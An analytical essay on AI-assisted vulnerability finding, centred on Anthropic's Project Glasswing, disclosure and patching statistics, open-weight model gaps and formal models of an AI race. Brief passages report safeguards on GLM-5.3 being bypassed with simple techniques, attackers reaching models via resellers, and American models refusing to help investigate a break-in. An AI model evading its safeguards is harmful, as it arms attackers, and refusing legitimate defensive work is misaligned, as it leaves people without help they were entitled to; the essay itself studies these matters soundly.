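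In the final of DARPA's second contest, in August 2025, teams used language models to search real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, which made them available to both defenders and attackers. The following spring, Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead gave defenders access to its AI first.

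### How Anthropic gave out access

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Some partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| May 19 | IBM announces that it has joined |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards |
| October 6 | Anthropic starts moving Glasswing members into a broader program with three levels of access |

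Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The partners could use the model only to defend their own software and open-source software. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

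The partners therefore had about three months, from March to early June, when the public had no model of this class. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not get everything the partners had.

Anthropic says that by May 22, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

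Firefox is a favorable case for premise 2. Mozilla employs people who know the code, it can release a fix without asking anyone else, and most copies of the browser update automatically.

### Whether the model or the spending found the flaws

Some security researchers doubted that Mythos Preview deserved the credit. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a public relations success and denied that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that developers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. One reader replied that without those details, Schneier could not rule out that the model was better.

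*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. On about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that partners received was clearly stronger.

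The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above in May. But these organizations had also begun to spend far more on searching, partly with Anthropic's credits. A company that searches ten times as much code will probably find more flaws, even with last year's model.

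The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of products, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This may show only that the earlier tools had left little to find. Still, Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage was more likely to be fewer false alarms and more accurate assessments of which flaws mattered. Both are useful when people have to check every report.

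Epoch AI's conclusion seems better supported than Schneier's flat denial. Even if it is right, a less advanced model with a large budget might have found many of the same flaws.

### Mosk's comparison of companies with and without access

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records to estimate the effect of access. The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all have a CVE number, an identifier from an international catalog of security flaws. The catalog records whose product each flaw affects and when the flaw became public. Other sources show who found it and whether attackers are known to have used it.

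The companies with access were IBM and the twelve launch partners, which included Anthropic. Before the launch, they each disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities per month. Disclosures were rising elsewhere too, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so Mosk compared growth rates, a method called difference-in-differences.

For example, suppose companies with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while companies without it go from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled in the first group and rose by half in the second. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, access doubled disclosures (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2).

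The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and makers of home routers. Anthropic does not allow companies controlled from China or Russia to use any of its models, so none of the 267 could have joined Glasswing. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated effect on disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | October 2025–September 2026 | +120% |
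| Chinese and Russian companies | October 2025–September 2026 | +120% |
| Chinese companies, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | October 2025–September 2026 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies | October 2025–May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese companies, with a pretend launch a year early | October 2024–September 2025 | About zero |

The last row checks the method by pretending the launch happened in April 2025. This showed no effect, which suggests that companies such as Microsoft and Google were not already pulling away from Chinese companies. Adding Russian companies made no difference because few of them publish flaws in the international catalog. Nine Russian companies contributed only ten vulnerabilities.

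The 26 large non-Chinese companies, among them Oracle, Intel and several banks, resemble the partners more closely. But the data behind the 40 percent estimate are compatible with anything from roughly no effect to a doubling. Mosk had to stop this comparison in May because some of these companies may have gained access after that, so it leaves out the period when disclosures rose most. Some of the 26 may also have been among the more than 40 unnamed organizations that received Mythos Preview at launch, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

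Chinese companies could not use Opus 4.6 either, although customers outside the excluded countries had been able to buy it since February 2026. In the version of the calculation that allows for Opus 4.6, about half of the partners' gain came from that model, while in another version nearly all of the gain came from Mythos Preview. The claim that disclosures more than doubled therefore fits a comparison between companies that could use Anthropic's models and companies that could not. How much of the increase came from having Mythos Preview before everyone else is less certain.

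Whatever caused the increase, it did not consist mainly of trivial flaws. Compared with Chinese companies, disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who is allowed to see a file, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals. The partners' own staff found about 4 vulnerabilities per company per month before the launch and about 32 afterward.

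The partners also do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number after confirming a flaw and publishes it when a fix is ready, and the median time between those two steps fell from 75 days to 22.

### Why a smaller share of exploited flaws need not mean fewer attacks

Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese companies. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the partners became safer, because a company can produce the same result without preventing any attacks.

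Suppose a group of companies discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. The companies then get a better bug finder and disclose 2,500 flaws, and attackers exploit the same 14. The share falls by 0.84 points to 0.56 percent, almost as large a drop as in Mosk's study, but attackers have as many flaws to use as before.

Mosk checked for this by counting the exploited flaws. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share to a rise in the total number of disclosed flaws, and calls the evidence for the decline "suggestive rather than established".

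The results for zero-days look more promising at first. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese companies and about 60 percent relative to the 26 others. One would expect this if the partners were finding flaws before attackers could use them.

However, the same dilution affects this figure. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, while the flaws they find by scanning their own code have usually not been seen in an attack. The number of zero-days did not change, but adding many of these other flaws to the total lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

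Mosk replies that it may be too early to see a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so finding other flaws in the same products would not have stopped them. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, and Mosk's estimate of the change in that number has a 95 percent range from a fall of roughly 70 percent to a rise of more than 80 percent. The study shows that attackers were not using most of the flaws the partners found, but it doesn't show whether they would have used them later, or that Glasswing failed to prevent attacks.

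The study gives somewhat stronger support to premise 4, that building protective AI helps defenders more than it arms attackers. Attackers did not exploit noticeably more of the partners' flaws within three months, even though publishing more than twice as many could have given them many more targets. The number of the partners' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds compared with the 26 other companies, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as the old ones. Mosk suggests that exploitation did not noticeably rise because attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws.

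That limit may not last, because automated attacks that take little effort could make more flaws worth exploiting. The count of exploited flaws covers those published up to May, with three months of follow-up, so it ends before the rise in AI-enabled attacks that began in September.

An even larger gap is that Mosk can see when a vendor released a fix but not when anyone installed it. The records look the same whether half of a vendor's customers never install the patch or all of them install it on the first day, even though the customers are much easier to attack in the first case.

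### The repair bottleneck

If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, companies might take longer over each repair. Mosk looked for such a slowdown in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The partners took no longer than before to fix the reported flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Groups that distribute versions of Linux also passed on the partners' fixes as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day.

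These figures include only flaws that vendors have disclosed, almost always with a fix. If a company can repair 100 flaws a month but starts finding 1,000, it could repair 100 immediately and leave the other 900 undisclosed, and its average repair time for disclosed flaws would still look short. Something like this may have happened. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. The two figures cover different organizations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many flaws are still waiting to be repaired.

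The queue is easier to see in open-source software, where Anthropic itself searches for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14 percent). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

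The latest figures, from November 2, cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with 75 out of 530 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* preserves the May count for flaws of every severity (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
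| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about 3 a day.

The 90-day period no longer explains much of the delay. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of them more than five months later. This figure may still be too low because some patches may be unannounced, and some of the reports do not describe real vulnerabilities, so maintainers will never patch them.

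Most of the flaws have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 real. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it knows of many confirmed flaws it has not yet passed on. A list of those flaws would be nearly as useful to a thief as the model.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says business customers used its scanning product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release in spring. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. For these customers, having staff who could approve and release a fix apparently mattered more than having the most advanced model.

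### VulnCheck's audit

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026. It also reported that maintainers had fixed 217 of Anthropic's nearly 38,000 findings, only 15 more than in early September.

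The figure of 217 is correct but incomplete. Cornelißen (2026), who runs an AI scanning service, explains in *Glasswing* that it counts only entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to its report. Anthropic's broader count was 421 in early September, so it rose by 208 while VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes. VulnCheck also divides by all the candidates, most of which maintainers have never seen and so could not have fixed. The resulting rate measures Anthropic's whole process, not how maintainers respond to reports.

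Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are more persuasive. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier audit for the company, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If other findings follow the same pattern, headline counts that rely on Claude's own ratings overstate the number of serious flaws. Outside firms and Anthropic's staff had found something similar in May, when they checked supposedly serious flaws and confirmed 62 percent as serious.

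Anthropic's accuracy figure of 94.2 percent is the share of reviewed findings that outside firms judged to be real. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not consider worth fixing. The reviewed findings make up about a sixth of the total. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 later reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

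Those reports came from a service that Anthropic launched in October to get around its shortage of reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes how Anthropic's strongest models regularly scan projects that ask for it, for free. Maintainers receive reports that nobody has checked, so they get warnings sooner but have to do the checking that was holding Anthropic up. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, because it was receiving so many. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

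The audit also hints at how often others rediscover the same flaws. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic took too long to report them, and 18 flaws were patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. If outsiders found most of the duplicates, more than a fifth of the 7,349 findings on the public list had a second finder within months, well above most of the older rates for such short periods. But some duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice, and the published figures do not separate the two.

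VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### Who was left out

Glasswing reached about 200 organizations in its first two months. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, and for most of them it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible use of a scarce resource, because a dentist's office with a Windows computer gets Microsoft's patches without running an AI model. But this approach does not help with the office's badly configured network or the booking system that a local programmer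 wrote ten years ago.

Companies outside the program may have benefited indirectly. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software and often earn a reward for each one. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in products from other non-Chinese vendors. They apparently moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. The launch may not explain the whole decline, since these researchers' reports on the partners' products had been falling gradually during 2025, but nothing suggests that they stopped looking for flaws.

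Old equipment is harder to protect. The June expansion brought in organizations from power, water and healthcare, and in October Anthropic recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). But where a machine can rarely be updated, or its manufacturer no longer makes patches, better bug finding mainly helps owners decide which machines to isolate.

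Excluding Chinese companies could also affect people elsewhere. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which people in many countries own and attackers often take over to attack others. Withholding the model from a router maker may keep a hostile government from getting it, but also leaves more weak routers on the internet. Chinese companies still benefit when Anthropic helps fix open-source software in their products.

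Countries friendly to the United States can lose access too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. By October Anthropic was again offering its most capable models to security professionals who qualified.

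Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national defense, and that few countries can afford to build their own. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They acknowledge that basic security failures still cause most successful intrusions, so a country without the best model is not yet defenseless. But the interruption exposed a weakness in any plan that relies on one careful developer. If a foreign government can have a model switched off within days, a hospital that depends on that model to find and block intruders is worse off than one with an ordinary firewall.

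### What would show that the head start prevented harm

The most useful evidence would be a fall in the number of exploited flaws, especially zero-days, in the partners' products. Mosk's estimates imply about 2,800 extra disclosures by the 13 companies in the first six months. If attackers would otherwise have found and exploited 1 percent of those flaws over the following year, early repairs would prevent about 28 exploited flaws, or a little over two a month. That would reduce the current rate of 6.5 a month by about a third.

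Researchers would need years of data to detect a smaller effect. If Glasswing reduced zero-days from four a month to three, the partners would have about 18 in six months instead of 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over three years they would have 108 instead of 144, which would be hard to explain by chance. But by then the comparison companies will have had similar models for most of that period, so researchers will struggle to tell what the head start contributed.

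Attackers' exploit collections could provide an answer sooner. Investigators sometimes recover exploits from a seized server, and the Shadow Brokers published a set of them. Suppose investigators found a collection from March 2026 with 50 secret exploits, and 15 of them used flaws that Glasswing partners had found and patched in April and May. That would be strong evidence that the patches had disabled working exploits that attackers held. If none of the 50 matched, the partners had probably been fixing flaws for which attackers had no exploits.

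Vendors could also publish the share of machines that had a patch installed when the first attack on the flaw began, which is missing from the patching statistics. Microsoft, Apple and Google can measure this for much of their software because the software reports its version when it checks for updates.

Break-ins are the most important outcome, but they may be a poor measure of Glasswing's effect for some time. The autumn 2026 attacks relied mostly on known weaknesses, so many would have worked even if Glasswing had removed every new flaw from the partners' products.

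Anthropic or another developer could make the next test much more informative by choosing who gets early access by lottery. If 300 organizations qualify and the developer can support only 150 at first, it could pick those 150 at random and admit the rest three months later. Researchers could then compare break-ins, repair times and exploited flaws between two groups that differed only by chance. The delay would leave some organizations exposed for longer, but a developer that can't admit everyone at once has to make some of them wait anyway.

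## Whether racing gives defenders a useful lead

Glasswing's partners had about three months with a bug finder that the public could not use. People who favor racing hope careful developers can make such leads longer by advancing faster. A longer lead helps defenders, but how much depends on how fast they can use it.

### What an extra month is worth

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining exposed systems every m months. If attackers get equal tools after L months, the share of systems that defenders protect in time is

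1 − 2^(−L/m)

If m is six months, a two-month lead protects 21 percent of the systems and a three-month lead protects 29 percent. If defenders instead halve m to three months and keep the two-month lead, they protect 37 percent. These numbers are illustrative, though the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports seem to have been slower than an m of six months.

Only the ratio of L to m matters, so halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the lead. Adding a month to the lead therefore helps more than halving the repair time only when the lead is shorter than one month. With a two-week lead, defenders protect 6 percent. An extra month raises that to 16 percent, while halving the repair time raises it to only 11 percent. Racing could also be the better choice if it gained much more than a month, since a six-month lead protects 50 percent.

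Delays at the start make extra time more valuable. If people need a month to check the first reports, only one month of a two-month lead is useful, and the two choices are equally good.

Some systems take so long to fix that neither choice achieves much. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, BISI points out that securing critical infrastructure may take years, while AI advances in months, and expects early access to give well-resourced defenders only a temporary advantage. If m is two years, a third month of lead raises the protected share from 6 to 8 percent.

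AI might shorten repair times too. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine organizations using AI to patch their suppliers' software without waiting for the supplier (*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security). They call this speculation and note that it raises questions about compatibility and liability. There are signs that vendors are already speeding up. Martin reports that the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

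But much of the delay is organizational rather than technical. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose warning Martin reported in September, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cited a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. A hospital that requires committee approval for software updates will still require it when better AI writes them.

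### How long leads last

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long defenders have to prepare, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this gap in hacking ability in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls it "a preparation time" for defenders.

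AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

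Other measurements broadly agree. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares the scores of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with those of earlier closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Epoch AI and Raschka, 2026) measures general ability, which is less direct evidence of hacking ability.

| Source | When | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
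| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had models like Mythos Preview, but that such models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

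Defenders' lead over attackers can be shorter than the time open-weight models take to catch up with commercial ones. According to Martin, the NCSC found that some attackers use "illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without the developer's permission. These attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, though they still have to get past any safeguards on the developer's servers. Someone who stole a model's files would avoid those safeguards too. A slightly older model is also good enough for some attacks. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the updates.

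On the other hand, attackers may take a while to use a capability after they get it. When the NCSC published its annual report on November 3, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but those attacks used known weaknesses.

The next gap may matter more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of its research systems in every completed run, without human help. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

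The test was easier for the models because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than intended. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on December 1, 2026, still treats the result as a reason for organizations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. The agency also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

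If the gap stays in that range and repairs take defenders six months, defenders will protect 37 to 50 percent of exposed systems before such a model is freely available. This supports premise 1, that attackers will get powerful AI no matter what careful developers do, but only while the leading developers keep advancing.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a way to use these gaps in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first model with a new ability is usually very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. She calls the period between the first model and widespread access an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments and companies can see what is coming and prepare, for example by securing software or improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

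Toner thinks this is more realistic than trying to keep the ability from spreading permanently. As costs fall, more and more people can build a dangerous model, so governments would have to watch a growing number of people to stop them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more hopeful about restrictions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model files from theft and having AI companies block malicious uses. The two approaches are compatible for a while, because restrictions that eventually fail can still lengthen the buffer.

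An adaptation buffer requires somebody to build the model first. If a careful developer builds it first and restricts access, defenders can use the model during the buffer, but there is no buffer if a careless developer builds it first and publishes it immediately. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with security partners for only two weeks before publishing the model's files, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. With a six-month repair time, that buffer would protect about 6 percent of exposed systems.

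The buffer that matters to defenders is the time between the first model and widespread access. It can be just as long if the first model arrives a year later, so the first developer does not need to move as fast as possible to create it.

### Three models of a race

Three mathematical models help explain when faster progress is good for defenders. They rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from, and their conclusions partly conflict.

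**More investment by both sides.** Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growing investment by both sides favors offense first and defense later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They assume that attackers and defenders search for the same limited set of flaws, and that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders have found and fixed it. They also find the pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army cannot guard a whole border but a large enough one can.

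In the first section's toy calculation, both sides had equal tools. In the next table, defenders have a constant lead, with their tool finding 20 more of a program's 100 flaws than the attackers' tool does. The table shows how many flaws attackers can expect to use as both tools improve.

| Defenders' tool finds | Attackers' tool finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
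|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 50 | 15 | 32.5 |
| 90 | 70 | 7 | 38.5 |

Faster progress with an unchanged lead therefore hurts defenders at first. It helps them later if they fix everything they find, which is an argument for getting through the dangerous middle period quickly. If they fix only half of what they find, their position keeps getting worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which developers can cut safety to improve their chances of winning. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

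A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e, for "enmity", measures how much developers mind losing to each other. Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ:

1. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower.
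2. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).
3. The follower has no reason to cut its safety and overtake if s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ ÷ e.
4. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With enmity e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.3 reduces it to 40 percent. This is the best theoretical support for premise 5, because a developer that is far ahead can take precautions without losing the race. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so an agreement that makes losing less bad could be just as useful as getting further ahead.

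The model also gives a reason to avoid a crowded race, since adding developers shrinks the leader's expected advantage. If each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two developers, but only a sixth with five. The model treats all developers as equally willing to cut safety, so it cannot describe a leader who would stay careful even at the risk of losing. It also leaves out attackers who misuse a safe AI, although deliberate misuse is the main danger in the history of malware.

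In Yun and colleagues' queue model, attackers exploit more flaws as the queue of unpatched flaws grows, while defenders can patch only up to a fixed rate. In their example, five flaws arrive per unit of time, and defenders can patch 2.5. They then suppose that AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast.

| | Successful exploits per unit of time |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.06 |
| AI speeds up attack and defense fourfold | 8.24 |
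| AI speeds up attack only | 13.23 |

As in the earlier queue example, exploits rise even when both sides speed up equally. The exact numbers are doubtful, since any flaw defenders do not patch must eventually leave the queue through an exploit. With five flaws arriving and at most 2.5 patched, there should be at least 2.5 exploits, not 2.06. Balancing arrivals against departures gives about 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits for the three cases, so the pattern still holds.

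Defenders can do well in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because the supply of flaws runs out. In Yun and colleagues' queue model, new flaws keep arriving, and faster AI increases the rate. Which model is more accurate depends on whether AI mostly finds old flaws or also writes a lot of new, flawed code. In both, defenders do much better if their repair capacity grows faster than the number of flaws. In another of Yun and colleagues' examples, doubling repair capacity while flaws arrived at the same rate cut exploits by about 95 percent.

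### If careful developers slow down

GLM-5.3 best illustrates the case for racing. If American developers had stopped in early 2026, Z.ai might still have released a model with similar abilities later, and defenders would not have had Mythos Preview to help them prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from competing for military advantage. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, suggests that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, no longer think these abilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

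On this view, careful developers would give up their influence without making anyone safer. They could no longer decide who gets the best model first or show what safeguards are possible. Safeguards can differ greatly between developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks in one evaluation.

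However, the label "careful" is disputed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also presents its models as a defense and offers to scan open-source software for bugs. The AI company Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help. But Z.ai concedes that it cannot control what people do with a model whose files are public. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, revisited his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a series of serious flaws became known in October. He describes that month as when the risks began to materialize, though he also sees emergency responders' heavy workload as a sign that the system is working.

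Opponents of racing reply that it speeds up the attackers' tools too. Later developers can learn from the leaders' published methods, copy their products and train on their models' answers. Suppose attackers need six months to match the defenders' current tools. If a race makes everyone advance 25 percent faster, attackers do so in 4.8 months. With a six-month repair time, the share of systems protected then falls from 50 to 43 percent, even though the defenders' technical advantage is as large as before. If everyone advanced at half the original speed, the lead would be 12 months and defenders would protect 75 percent of systems.

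The gap in months between open-weight models and the leading models may have shrunk because all models were improving faster, without open-weight models catching up technically. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months is about 0.8 to 1.3 doublings at the slower rate, and the 2026 gap of 4 to 7 months is about 0.9 to 1.5 doublings at the faster rate. This comparison is only suggestive because the two estimates cover overlapping periods.

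How long a lead lasts after the leaders slow down depends on how much the followers slow down too. Suppose both groups move at the same speed, with the leaders six months ahead, and the leaders then cut their speed in half. If the followers keep their old speed, they catch up after 12 months, but if they slow down by a quarter because they have less to copy, they need 24 months. Nobody has measured how much followers slow down, and the amount probably differs between a company that trains on other models' answers and one that does its own research.

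Leading AI companies can also give defenders a head start without building faster, by waiting to sell a model they have already built. Anthropic's partners got theirs this way. That head start lasts only until another company releases something comparable, which OpenAI did within weeks, so a longer one requires an agreement between companies or a law.

PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* concludes that nobody should build AI far smarter than people, because users install patches more slowly than attackers can exploit flaws and because nobody knows how to defend against what such an AI might invent. That would remove the need for a lead, but only if everyone complied. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would, but they also oppose a race for dominance. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems close to a decisive lead, so a very large lead might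 be dangerous to seek as well as hard to keep.

The evidence therefore supports keeping at least one careful developer near the front more than it supports making that developer go faster. Premise 5 requires racing to be necessary, but developers and governments can also lengthen a lead by restricting access, or make better use of it by repairing systems sooner. The case for racing would be stronger if followers turned out to advance at the same speed whatever the leaders did, or if racing could gain years instead of weeks.

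### Agreements to limit the pace

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control.

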